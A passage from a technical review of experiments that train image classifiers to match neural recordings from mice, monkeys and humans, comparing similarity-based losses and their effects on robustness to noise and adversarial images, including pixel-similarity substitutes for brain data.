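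where σ_c and σ_n are adjustable. The logarithms stop training from shrinking both losses simply by making the σs enormous. Setting the derivatives with respect to the σs to zero gives σ_c² = 2L_task and σ_n² = L_neural, so each weighted loss equals exactly ½. At that balance, a 1% cut in the neural loss is worth as much as a 1% cut in the task loss, however well the network is doing at either. With a fixed α, by contrast, the experimenter has to find a good exchange rate by trial.

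A readout's weakness is that it can absorb linear changes in the layer. If an invertible matrix A transforms the activity from X to XA, the readout can change from B to A⁻¹B, and the predictions stay the same because XA × A⁻¹B = XB. Suppose one unit responds to faces and another to houses. Measured relative to their average responses, they give (1, 0) for a photograph of a face, (0, 1) for a house and (1, 1) for a face in front of a house. If the second unit's responses shrink to a hundredth of their size, a readout that predicts a house-sensitive neuron can compensate by multiplying that unit's weight by 100. But the cosine similarity between the layer's responses to the face and to the combined photograph rises from 0.71 to almost exactly 1, because the house now barely affects the layer's activity.

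Li and colleagues chose to match similarities because, they argued, similarities constrain the network more tightly than a readout does. A penalty on large readout weights would narrow the difference, since a weight of 100 would then add heavily to the loss.

Wide layers make the problem worse. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure unaffected by invertible linear changes gives the same score to every layer with at least as many units as there are images, provided the layer's responses to them are linearly independent. For a readout, that score is a perfect fit, so a layer of 1,000 units could exactly fit any recordings of responses to 956 images, even meaningless ones. The training loss would then give the network no signal to learn from.

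Predicting a layer's units from the recordings, rather than the recordings from the units, gives an idea of how much of the layer a readout leaves unconstrained. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) did this in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, using 168 recording sites in monkey IT to predict the units of a network trained without recordings. The sites explained only 12% of the variance of an average unit, far less than the units explained of the neurons. Some of this shortfall is probably due to the small number of sites. An extra loss term that concentrated the network's activity in fewer dimensions raised the figure to 29%, although the units then predicted the neurons less well.

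### Comparing whole tables with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of similarities as a whole. After subtracting each unit's and each neuron's average, let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of the layer's responses to images i and j, and Lᵢⱼ the same for the neurons. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

with every sum running over all pairs of images. The score is 1 when the tables are proportional, and 1 − CKA can serve as a loss. Dot products depend on how strongly an image drives the population as well as on the pattern it evokes, so CKA keeps information about response strength that cosines discard. Li and colleagues note that their own loss behaves much like CKA when the similarities are not close to −1 or 1.

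CKA has a flaw that matters especially in training. The sums include each image paired with itself, and the dot product of a response with itself is never negative, so the two tables agree along the diagonal whatever the images were. With few images and many units, the diagonal dominates. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two tables of random numbers, which simplifies to

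1 / √[(1 + (N + 1)/P₁)(1 + (N + 1)/P₂)],

for N images, P₁ neurons and P₂ units. With 168 neurons, 10,000 units and 3,200 images, unrelated data score about 0.19. In a training batch of 50 images, they score about 0.87. The formula also suggests that a network could raise its score merely by spreading its activity over more independent dimensions, without responding to any particular image more as the brain does.

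Murphy and colleagues found the same problem in real recordings of people looking at pictures. Shuffling the fMRI responses among the images lowered the standard score only slightly. With magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, shuffling made no difference. A debiased version of CKA, which corrects for the diagonal, gave zero for shuffled data and small positive scores for correctly ordered fMRI data. The correction had been available since 2019, but they point out that earlier studies using CKA to measure or induce resemblance to brains did not report applying it. The pairwise loss of Li and colleagues avoids the problem because it never compares a photograph with itself.

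The choice of images also affects what CKA measures. According to *Dogs aren't Cars*, when the images span many categories, the score mostly reflects category structure that any competent classifier would share. Restricting the images to dog breeds removed that shared structure and revealed differences between representations within the category. A loss based on recordings from monkeys viewing elephants, faces and cars might therefore reward a network largely for distinctions it already learns from its training labels.

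### Why these losses do not constrain single units

Cosine similarity and CKA have a blind spot of their own. Rotating a layer's activity changes what every unit responds to but leaves all lengths and angles between responses alone. Here are the face unit and the house unit again, before and after a rotation by 45 degrees:

| Photograph | Unit 1 before | Unit 2 before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 after |
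| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| House | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Face and house | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Before the rotation, each unit responds to one kind of object. Afterwards, unit 2 responds to both kinds, and unit 1's response rises for faces and falls for houses. The similarity between the face and the house is still 0, and the similarity of either one to the combined photograph is still 0.71. For a layer of any size, a rotation Q turns the table of dot products XXᵀ into XQQᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ because QQᵀ = I.

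A network can therefore match a brain perfectly on these measures even if none of its units behaves like a recorded neuron. The loss constrains the population as a whole, while other influences determine what each unit does. One such influence is the activation function, which typically sets each unit's negative values to zero and so treats the units' own axes differently from all other directions. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tests whether constraints like this make certain axes useful for the task, using a loss that explicitly rewards or penalises alignment with particular axes. Unlike a similarity loss, this loss can distinguish the two halves of the table above.

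Kornblith and colleagues argue that rotation should not affect a similarity measure, because two networks trained from different random starting weights may represent the same feature in different units. They think stretching should affect it, because networks learn high-variance directions first, and separately trained networks tend to share those directions.

### Letting small networks translate between brain and machine

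Pirlot and colleagues think that matching similarity matrices is too strict because it would force an entire layer to resemble their small sample of neurons. They also object that it would weight noisy neurons as heavily as reliable ones and miss matches that involve a strongly nonlinear relationship. The noise objection does not apply to Li and colleagues, who weighted their neurons, and the sample-size objection is weaker for them because they had thousands of cells.

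The alternative that Pirlot and colleagues propose builds on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA looks for a weighted sum of the units, with weights a, and a weighted sum of the neurons, with weights b, that rise and fall together across images as closely as possible. Their correlation is

ρ = aᵀΣ_xy b / √(aᵀΣ_xx a × bᵀΣ_yy b),

where Σ_xy holds the covariances between units and neurons, and Σ_xx and Σ_yy hold those within each group. It then finds further pairs of sums in new directions. Noisy or irrelevant neurons simply get small weights. Deep CCA first passes each side through a small network of its own, f for the units and g for the neurons, which allows the relationship to be nonlinear. The loss is

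−(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_C) / C, calculated from f(X) and g(Y),

so a perfect match gives −1. Pirlot and colleagues used C = 10, with three hidden layers of 1,024 units in each side network.

This is the least strict of the losses described here. It requires only that ten quantities derived from the layer match ten derived from the brain, and the side networks can compensate for linear changes and many nonlinear ones on both sides. These networks are also large for the amount of data. The one on the brain's side has 800 inputs and about 2.9 million weights, and there were 956 images. It could learn suitable outputs for many of those images individually, which would improve the match without making the classifier more like a brain. This may help explain why shuffled recordings improved accuracy almost as much as real ones in this study, though shuffling did reduce the gain in adversarial robustness.

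Jain and colleagues kept the side networks but replaced the correlation with losses from self-supervised learning, in which networks learn without labels. One of these, InfoNCE, rewards the network for matching an image to the brain's response to that image rather than to other images in the batch:

−ln[exp(s_match/τ) / Σ exp(s_k/τ)].

Here s is the cosine similarity between two outputs, s_match is its value for the correct pairing, the sum covers the correct pairing and the wrong ones, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Another loss, VICReg, penalises the squared distance between the two outputs for the same image. Both side networks could minimise that penalty alone by giving the same constant output for every image, so VICReg also penalises outputs that vary too little across images and different outputs that duplicate each other.

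### Optimising the score directly

All these methods assume that a network with a high score has acquired something important from the brain. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption without a network in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They started with a table of random numbers the same size as a set of neural recordings from monkeys, and adjusted the numbers step by step until a chosen similarity score between the two came close to 1. As the score rose, they checked whether a simple classifier could read the same information from the table as from the real neurons, such as whether the monkey was supposed to attend to the colour or the motion of some dots.

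A high similarity score did not guarantee that a table held as much task information as the recorded neurons. On recordings from the frontal eye field, an area involved in directing gaze, tables with CKA scores near 1 still held less information about the monkey's task than the neurons did. The same was true of tables that scored high on an ordinary linear readout, and on some readouts that penalized large weights and were tested on held-out conditions. The measures also had no common threshold for a good score. In one dataset, the score at which most of the task information had appeared ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

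The explanation for CKA lies in how it treats variance. Principal components are the independent directions along which a population's activity varies, ordered from most variance to least. If noise replaces component k and everything else stays perfect, Cloos and colleagues show that

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along component i. Suppose that a population has two components, with variances of 10 and 1. Losing the smaller one completely lowers CKA from 1 to 100/101, or 0.99. A training process that maximises CKA therefore gains almost nothing by learning that component, even if it carries the information the animal needs. A related measure called normalised Bures similarity depends on the variances without squaring them, and falls to 10/11, or 0.91. Angular Procrustes, which rotates one set of responses to fit the other as well as possible and then measures the remaining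 angle, falls to about 0.73.

This complicates the argument of Kornblith and colleagues for respecting scale. Large components may be the ones networks share most consistently, but small ones can still matter for behaviour. When Cloos and colleagues optimised two scores at once on the frontal eye field data, they found that a high Procrustes score required a high CKA score, but CKA could be high while Procrustes was low. Procrustes would thus make a stricter loss term. The difference may matter less for telling existing networks apart. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight common measures and found that both Procrustes and linear CKA were very good at separating trained from untrained networks.

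Each number in the artificial tables could change independently, whereas a real network has to produce all its responses with one set of weights and also has to classify photographs. The experiments of Cloos and colleagues therefore show only what is possible at a high similarity score, and a task loss could supply some of the information that the similarity loss neglects. But a resemblance term is supposed to add information that the labels do not provide, and if that information lies in the brain's smaller components, CKA is a poor way to transfer it.

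## Experiments on image classifiers trained to match recordings

To test a resemblance term on an image classifier, researchers train the same network with and without the term. They then compare the two versions on damaged or adversarial images that neither was trained on. Most also train a version on shuffled recordings. The experiments differ in species, brain area and type of image damage, and their results only partly agree.

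### Mouse recordings, noise and adversarial attacks

Li and colleagues published their mouse experiment in 2019. Their networks are small by current standards, but their controls are still among the most informative. They trained ResNet-18 on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and added random noise to the test images. At the highest noise level, averaged over five training runs, the network trained on labels alone was right about 20% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The network also trained to match the mouse similarities was right about 50% of the time and lost only a little accuracy on clean images. A 34-layer network trained on 100 categories showed the same pattern, and the benefit grew with the weight α on the resemblance term.

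The team also tried three other targets. The first was the mouse similarity matrix with its photographs shuffled. The second came from VGG-19, an artificial network already trained on a large set of photographs. It used the layer that earlier work had found most similar to V1. These two targets made the classifier more robust to noise, but less than the correctly ordered mouse similarities did. The third used the mouse's measured responses without the digital twin and did not give the same improvement.

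Li and colleagues attribute that failure to the variability of the raw responses. This is plausible, but the twin was also heavily regularised, so the experiment cannot fully separate the mouse's contribution from the twin's.

To measure adversarial robustness, the team searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify each of 1,000 test images, and took the median size of these changes. A larger median means a more robust network. The L∞ size of a change is the largest alteration to any one pixel, and the L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared alterations.

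| Training | Median L∞ change | Median L2 change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Labels and VGG-19 similarities | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Labels and shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Labels and mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

Shuffled similarities raised the L∞ median by 0.0005 and correctly ordered ones by 0.0009, so over half of the gain did not depend on how the mouse's neurons responded to any particular photograph. For L2 the share was half. The team did not try similarities calculated from the pixels, which are much easier to obtain and which others later used in place of the mouse data.

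The changes are also tiny in absolute terms. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one grey level in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or 0.0039. Changing each pixel by less than 0.9 of a grey level was enough to make the mouse-matched network misclassify half of the test images. For the network trained on labels alone, the figure was 0.6 of a grey level. With adversarial training and no recordings, the median change needed was 0.029, or about 7 grey levels.

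Li and colleagues reply that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and targets one kind of change to the image, so networks trained that way do worse on other kinds. Their own network improved on several measures. In later tests with more attacks, they report clear gains in robustness to attacks measured by L1 (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), L2 and L∞. The text of their appendix says that attacks altering as few pixels as possible (L0) worked equally well on every network, but a caption there lists L0 among the gains. They argue from the L0 result that their network's robustness didn't come merely from gradients that attacks couldn't use, since that would have made it look robust to L0 attacks too. They also mention preliminary improvements in transfer to new domains and in learning from few examples, but give no figures.

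### Monkey V1 and fourteen kinds of damage

In 2021, Safarani and colleagues tested a classifier on images with 14 kinds of damage, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital damage, at five levels of severity. Their recordings came from 458 V1 neurons in two awake monkeys, which saw 24,075 photographs for 120 milliseconds each. The classifier, a version of VGG-19, learned to sort 100,000 small greyscale photographs into 200 categories.

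Matching the monkey data improved accuracy on 9 of the 14 kinds of damage, mainly in the noise, blur and digital groups. Accuracy in the weather group did not improve. The team divided the network's accuracy on each kind of damage by the ordinary network's and averaged these ratios. The average was 118%, which would turn an accuracy of 20% into 23.6%. When the responses were shuffled so that they no longer belonged to the right images, the average was 98%, so the overall benefit disappeared, unlike in the experiment with mice.

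There was a cost. Accuracy on clean images fell from 49.3% to 46.3%, and the shuffled control fell further, to 44.7%.

The score of 118% came from responses that a digital twin predicted for all 100,000 of the classifier's photographs. When the team used the monkeys' measured responses, the score was 109%, so raw recordings can help by themselves, which the mouse experiment had left in doubt. Removing noise may not explain the difference, because the measured responses also covered only 24,000 photographs, which were not the ones the network was learning to classify.

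Safarani and colleagues also estimated the most that matching an early layer could achieve. They trained another network on damaged images, froze its layers up to the matched one and retrained the rest on clean images. They then used a readout fitted to the monkey data to turn this network's activity into artificial neural responses to clean photographs, and trained a new network to match those responses. The new network was in most cases nearly as robust as the one trained on damaged images, and its accuracy on clean images, 49.6%, was as good as the ordinary network's.

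The network matched to real monkey data often came close to the same upper limit. If an early layer can add little more, further gains would have to come from later layers, which V1 recordings do not constrain in this design.

The team trained networks with 12 different mixes of classification and neural data, and those that predicted the V1 responses better were also more robust. With shuffled responses, the estimated effect of better prediction on robustness was about 200 times smaller.

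### Accuracy gains in a small network and a larger one

Pirlot and colleagues aimed to use recordings to improve ordinary accuracy as well. They used data from 2015, recorded in V1 of three anaesthetised monkeys that saw each image 20 times. Their network was CORnet-Z, a simple model with four convolutional layers that stand for V1, V2, V4 and IT, and they used the deep CCA loss to match its first layer to the recordings. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 47.4% to 52.3%, compared with 49.5% for an earlier method that matched similarity matrices.

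Training with shuffled recordings came within 0.4 percentage points of this result, so roughly nine-tenths of the gain did not depend on how the monkeys' neurons responded to particular images. The loss may have acted mostly as a general regulariser in a small network that had room to improve.

The evidence for using real recordings is stronger for adversarial robustness. Pirlot and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which alters every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Against moderate attacks, the network trained on real recordings did best, followed by the shuffled control and then the ordinary network. The advantage over the ordinary network disappeared as the attacks grew stronger. This is a fairly easy test because the method takes a single step, and a network that resists one large step can still fail against a series of small ones. Li and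 colleagues' search takes many steps.

The accuracy gain almost disappeared when the team repeated the experiment with a better classifier, the 50-layer network ResNet-50. With three training runs per setting, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 68.6% at the best setting, and giving the recordings more weight lowered accuracy. Pirlot and colleagues had suspected beforehand that a network this good already forms brain-like representations. Another possible reason is that the larger network also trained on flipped and rotated copies of the photographs. This is itself a form of regularisation, so it may have reduced how much the recordings could improve accuracy.

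### IT, and several areas at once

IT is a more promising area for object recognition than V1, because small shifts in the picture or the animal's gaze affect its neurons less. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) used a loss based on CKA to match the later stages of CORnet-S to monkey IT. CORnet-S is a deeper relative of CORnet-Z with recurrent connections, and it had already learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In their survey, Mineault and colleagues list 188 neurons and 2,880 images for the experiment.

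The network became more robust to adversarial attacks. It also resembled IT more closely when the team tested it with animals and images held out of training, which suggests that the match was more than superficial. This evidence is weaker if the held-out score is an uncorrected CKA, because its bias would also raise the score for new animals.

Jain and colleagues expected to do better by matching V1, V4 and IT together. They used recordings of 166 V1 neurons responding to 7,250 images, and of 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT responding to 3,200 images. They trained the classifier CORnet-Z on CIFAR-100 and tested it on images corrupted in 19 ways.

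Their statistics are the strictest in this group of experiments. They trained every version ten times and compared runs in pairs that shared the same starting weights and order of training images, so that chance differences in training would largely cancel out. They also corrected for the number of tests, because with 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by luck alone.

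Matching the recordings produced few significant gains. With the deep CCA loss, matching IT alone helped with pixelation and JPEG compression, but matching V1 alone, V4 alone or all three areas together produced no significant improvement on any kind of damage. The two losses from self-supervised learning did somewhat better when the network matched all three areas. VICReg improved accuracy on images with altered contrast, altered colour saturation, fog or frost, and InfoNCE helped only with contrast.

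Under deep CCA, shuffling the recordings sharply reduced robustness to all 19 kinds of damage, even though correctly ordered recordings had not made the network significantly more robust than an ordinary one. The gap between real and shuffled data therefore arose largely because the shuffled data made the network less robust. To show that real recordings help, a network trained on them must be more robust than both the shuffled control and the ordinary network. The VICReg network was more robust than both for contrast, fog and frost. Under InfoNCE, shuffling made no difference, so that method's one improvement cannot be attributed to what the neurons signalled about each image.

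These findings partly conflict with those of Safarani and colleagues, who found no benefit for the weather group, whereas fog and frost were two of the four successes here. The recordings, networks and losses all differed, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Still, if training to match recordings made networks generally resistant to damage, the two experiments should have agreed better on which kinds of damage the networks resist.

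The result is easier to reconcile with that of Dapello and colleagues because they measured adversarial robustness, not corruption robustness. Jain and colleagues add that the earlier team used a deeper network, pretrained it on ImageNet and trained it with a different loss. They also think that the images shown to monkeys in the earlier study, which were of single objects from ten categories, may have evoked more consistent responses and so regularised the network more strongly.

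### Human brain scans

Human fMRI covers many visual areas at once, so researchers can compare them as training targets. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public set of high-resolution scans of people looking at everyday photographs. For each of seven regions, they trained an artificial network to predict one person's responses to 9,841 photographs. They then used the predicted responses to guide a ResNet-18 as it learned to classify images from 50 ImageNet categories.

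The attack searched in many small steps for the most damaging change within a fixed limit per pixel. Networks guided by V1 and V2 resisted it better than an unguided network. Robustness was higher with guidance from V4, higher still with guidance from three later regions, and highest with guidance from the temporal-occipital region, TO. Networks that learned from shuffled V1 responses, shuffled TO responses or the output of an untrained predictor were about as vulnerable as the unguided one. Unlike Li and colleagues, this team found almost no benefit from shuffled data.

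The ranking held for four other attacks and for CIFAR-100, where the benefit was smaller. It also held when the team froze the networks and used their features to caption photographs, so the robustness was not specific to classification. The main results come from the participant with the cleanest data, and three other people's scans gave a similar ranking.

The team plotted each network's accuracy under attack divided by its accuracy on clean images. On this measure, a resemblance term that lowers clean accuracy can look protective even if it doesn't improve accuracy under attack. Suppose one network scores 80% on clean images and 20% under attack, and another scores 60% and 18%. The second is worse on both, but its normalised score is 30%, compared with 25% for the first.

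Figures from Safarani and colleagues show that the effect of dividing by clean accuracy can be large. Their shuffled control scored 98% of the ordinary network's accuracy on damaged images. Dividing by clean accuracy raises this to 0.98 × 49.3/44.7, or 108%, which makes the control appear more robust than the ordinary network. The score for the network trained on real monkey data rises from 118% to 126%. Normalisation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern in the fMRI experiment, because the shuffled controls were also normalised and showed no comparable benefit, but it makes the size of the gains hard to judge.

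The rise along the visual hierarchy also has other possible explanations. All seven resemblance terms acted just after the network's last convolutional block. A network guided by V1 therefore had to reproduce V1 responses from its most abstract features, while a network guided by a later region had a more natural match. The order might be different if each region guided a layer at a corresponding depth. Shao and colleagues raise signal quality as another possibility. TO had the highest noise ceiling and the most accurate predictor. It is also known for responding to motion, so its role in recognising objects does not by itself explain why it ranked highest.

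Shao and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that brain guidance helps only by making the loss change more smoothly with the image. An adversarial attack succeeds when a small change to the image produces a large change in the loss, so anything that smooths this relationship should help. The brain-guided networks were smoother. For comparison, the team trained five networks with stronger weight decay, the ordinary penalty on large weights, which also has a smoothing effect. They attacked both groups with adversarial images made to fool the unguided network. At similar levels of smoothness, the brain-guided networks resisted these images better, so smoothing alone does not account for their advantage.

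The title of *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) summarises what training with human EEG achieved.

### Whether the networks behave more like people

Dapello and colleagues report that training CORnet-S to match monkey IT also brought it closer to human behaviour on several benchmarks, which greater robustness alone would not guarantee. This is interesting because the network's designers had tested hundreds of architectures against measures of brain and behavioural similarity, yet its errors were still not very human before this training.

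*Beyond accuracy* (2020) used Cohen's κ to measure how consistently two observers get the same images right and wrong. κ is 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331. CORnet-S and people had a κ of 0.066, about the same as the 0.068 for ResNet-50, an ordinary network, and below the 0.080 for AlexNet, a network from 2012. If two observers are each right on 80% of images, they would agree on 68% of images by chance, 70.1% with a κ of 0.066, and 78.6% with a κ of 0.331. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with each other, so they erred on many of the same images.

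Choosing an architecture for its similarity to the brain had therefore done little to improve this measure of behaviour. Training directly on IT recordings may do more, but a network that improves from such a low base can still be far from human. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* notes that the error patterns of robust networks, measured with κ, still differ from those of people. It also cites evidence that adversarially trained networks may not use human-like features unless they are explicitly aligned with people.

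Shao and colleagues tested networks for another human trait, a preference for shape over texture, using images such as a llama with the surface of broccoli. Ordinary networks mostly classified these images by texture. Networks guided by brain data classified them by shape more often, especially when the data came from later brain regions. V2 was an exception. Networks guided by it classified by shape less often than those guided by V1, which the team links to V2's possible role in processing texture. Strong weight decay also shifted networks towards shape, but less than brain data did.

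These percentages exclude answers that named neither object, so a network could score higher by naming the texture less often, even if it named the shape no more often. Even so, the comparison with weight decay suggests that brain data changed what the networks used, rather than only making them less sensitive.

Pirlot and colleagues asked whether their network's mistakes had become more reasonable. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 categories into 20 broader classes, so calling a mouse a hamster is a mistake within the class of small mammals. The share of images placed in the right broad class rose from 59% to 64.5%, mostly because the network labelled more images correctly. Among the images the network got wrong, the share placed in the right broad class rose from about 22% to 26%. The errors became slightly more sensible, but no person took the same test, so this does not show that the errors became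 more human.

### What changed inside the networks

One proposed explanation for the robustness is that brain data makes networks rely less on fine detail. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles across an image, so a broad shadow has a low frequency and fur has a high one. Attackers can alter fine detail without anyone noticing, so a network that relied on coarse structure might be harder to fool. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* linked neural regularisation to greater reliance on low frequencies.

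Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested this idea on the networks from the fMRI experiment. An adversarial change of limited size is concentrated at the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive, so it indicates which frequencies the network relies on. Guidance from higher brain regions increased reliance on the lowest frequencies (below 3.5 cycles per image) and on a middle band (28 to 56 cycles), which earlier work had found critical when people recognise objects. Across the networks, reliance on the middle band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness.

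The team then trained new networks to have these preferences without using any brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the pattern at all frequencies outside a chosen band. Networks that learned to rely on the middle band were less robust than ordinary ones, despite the near-perfect correlation. Networks that learned to rely on low frequencies were slightly more robust, but their preferences shifted much further than those of networks trained with brain data. Networks trained to have both preferences were also less robust than ordinary ones.

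A preference for certain frequencies therefore looks more like a side effect of matching the brain than the cause of the benefit. Shao and colleagues favour a geometric explanation, in which higher visual areas arrange their responses so that different objects are easier to tell apart. They acknowledge that altering the training images is a crude way to impose a frequency preference, because real neurons in one area vary widely in the frequencies they respond to.

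Safarani and colleagues also found that frequency was only part of the explanation. They reconstructed images from the activity of the matched layer under a limit on total contrast, so the available contrast went to the features the layer was most sensitive to. In reconstructions of noisy photographs, the ordinary network kept more of the background noise, while the monkey-matched network emphasised edges and the boundaries of objects. When the team gave the noisy photograph the same mix of frequencies as the reconstruction, the photograph still had more noise and weaker edges.

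On 70 clean photographs, the monkey-matched network also put more contrast into the regions where a separate model predicted that people would look. This fits a theory that V1 helps direct attention to conspicuous parts of a scene. The network trained on damaged images did not show this emphasis, so the two networks may be robust for different reasons. Safarani and colleagues stress that the evidence is correlational, and nobody has shown that the emphasis causes the robustness.

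### The experiments compared

| Study | Recordings | Network | Main result against the same network without the term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | Mouse V1, about 8,000 neurons per session, 5,000 images | ResNet-18 | About 50% accuracy instead of 20% in the heaviest noise; shuffled data gave over half of the L∞ gain |
| Safarani and colleagues, 2021 | Monkey V1, 458 neurons, 24,075 images | VGG-19 | 118% of the ordinary accuracy on damaged images, 98% with shuffled data; clean accuracy down 3 points |
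| Pirlot and colleagues, 2022 | Monkey V1, about 100 neurons per session, 956 images | CORnet-Z | Clean accuracy up 4.9 points, nearly as much with shuffled data; up 0.5 points in ResNet-50 |
| Dapello and colleagues, 2023 | Monkey IT, 188 neurons, 2,880 images | CORnet-S | More adversarial robustness and a closer match to human behaviour |
| Shao and colleagues, 2024 | Human fMRI, seven regions, 9,841 images | ResNet-18 | More adversarial robustness, highest for later regions; little or none with shuffled data |
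| Jain and colleagues, 2026 | Monkey V1, V4 and IT, 422 neurons and sites, up to 7,250 images | CORnet-Z | With all three areas, gains on 4 of 19 kinds of damage with VICReg, 1 with InfoNCE and none with deep CCA |

Because the two networks in each comparison share an architecture and a set of labelled photographs, a reliable difference between them is caused by the resemblance term, but the design does not show which part of the term was responsible. Adding recordings often also adds pictures that the ordinary network is not trained on, and three of the teams also passed on whatever their digital twins had learned. Shuffled controls include these extras, so they can show that the pairing of images and responses matters, but not that the responses had to come from a brain. Showing that requires comparison with a rival target that also carries correct information about each image, such as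 the VGG-19 features that Li and colleagues tried.

These experiments also do not show whether the benefit would survive in larger and better networks. CORnet-S, the newest design in the table, dates from 2019. Pirlot and colleagues made the only direct comparison of a small network with a stronger one, and they found a much smaller accuracy gain in the stronger one. Larger sets of recordings exist. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) recorded responses in the IT cortex of seven monkeys to 8,233 natural images over 109 sessions. They used the recordings to test how well networks predict neurons' responses to unfamiliar kinds of image, but the same data could serve as a training target.

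A demanding test would train a network to match recordings in addition to adversarial training, a combination that Li and colleagues proposed in 2019. In simulations by Mineault and colleagues, matching a robust artificial teacher added almost nothing to adversarial training.

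## Experiments that replace recordings with something simpler

A researcher can test whether the responses have to come from a brain by keeping the loss term and replacing the recordings with something easy to calculate, such as how alike two images are pixel by pixel. If the substitute works as well, the recordings were unnecessary for training the network, though they may have led researchers to a useful loss.

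### Pixels in place of mouse neurons

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *A Brain-Inspired Regularizer for Adversarial Robustness*, tried this with the mouse experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained digital twins on the published mouse data and calculated the similarity between the predicted responses to each pair of photographs. They also calculated the cosine similarity between the two photographs' pixel values. The two sets of similarities correlated strongly, which is plausible because V1 is the first area of the cortex to process visual input.

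The team then repeated the experiment with pixel similarities as the target, keeping the same loss, the same type of classifier (ResNet-18) and the same greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. They tested the networks with random noise and two black-box attacks, which do not use the tested network's weights or gradients. A transferred attack computes damaging changes for an ordinary network and applies them to the network being tested. A boundary attack starts with an image altered heavily enough that the network misclassifies it, then gradually shrinks the alteration while keeping the image misclassified. Plain pixel similarities helped modestly against Gaussian noise and the boundary attack, but not against the transferred attack.

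When the team compared the two similarity matrices by eye, they saw the same patterns in both, with more contrast in the mouse's. They therefore exaggerated the pixel similarities, using a threshold T between 0 and 1:

S_target = 1 if S_pixel > T, −1 if S_pixel < −T, and 0 otherwise.

Consider three tiny images of four pixels each: A = (0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1), B = (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2) and C = (0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.1). All three have an average brightness of 0.5. Subtracting it turns A into (0.4, 0.2, −0.2, −0.4), B into (0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3) and C into (0.4, −0.2, 0.2, −0.4). The cosine similarity of A and B is then

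0.36 / (√0.40 × √0.36) = 0.95,

and that of A and C is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60. With T at 0.8, the value the team used for CIFAR-10, the target is 1 for A and B and 0 for A and C. (In practice the team moved targets of 1 and −1 very slightly towards 0, because arctanh is infinite at those values.)

The threshold can change whether training raises or lowers a pair's similarity. Suppose the network's similarity for A and C is 0.5. The plain target of 0.60 gives a loss of (0.549 − 0.693)² = 0.02 for the pair, and training raises the similarity. The thresholded target of 0 gives a loss of 0.549² = 0.30, and training lowers it.

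According to Attias and colleagues, the target treats two photographs with nearly the same pixels like an image and its adversarial copy, which should evoke the same response. Most other pairs should evoke unrelated responses. Two photographs of different things seldom have a pixel similarity above 0.8, so 0 is probably by far the most common target, and the loss mostly pushes the responses to different photographs apart.

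Networks trained on the thresholded target were about as robust as networks trained on the mouse similarities in all three tests. The comparison may slightly favour the thresholded target, because the team chose T and α partly by checking that they made the network more robust. The team also trained the mouse-matched networks with α at 10, whereas Li and colleagues had used 20 in their main experiment and found that the benefit grew with α.

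The method also worked with colour photographs, which the mouse data could not easily support, and with few images. The team normally used 5,000, but 1,000 or even 100 still improved robustness. A hundred images form 4,950 pairs, and each pair's target has three possible values and so carries at most 1.6 bits, which means all the targets together hold less than 8,000 bits. The network is therefore unlikely to have learned much about the visual world from them. A general change in how it responds to images is a better explanation for the improved robustness.

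The change seems to be that the regularised networks relied more on coarse structure than ordinary ones did. The team found this by measuring which spatial frequencies made up the smallest alterations that fooled each network. Across 15 kinds of everyday image damage, the regularised networks gained most on the high-frequency kinds, such as Gaussian noise, and gained nothing on some others. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* had already reported the same reliance on coarse structure in networks trained on the mouse data, so the pixel target and the mouse data give a similar kind of protection as well as a similar amount. A likely reason is that natural photographs have most of their contrast at low frequencies. Fine detail therefore barely affects the pixel similarity of two photographs, and training a network on that similarity does little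 to make it respond to fine detail.

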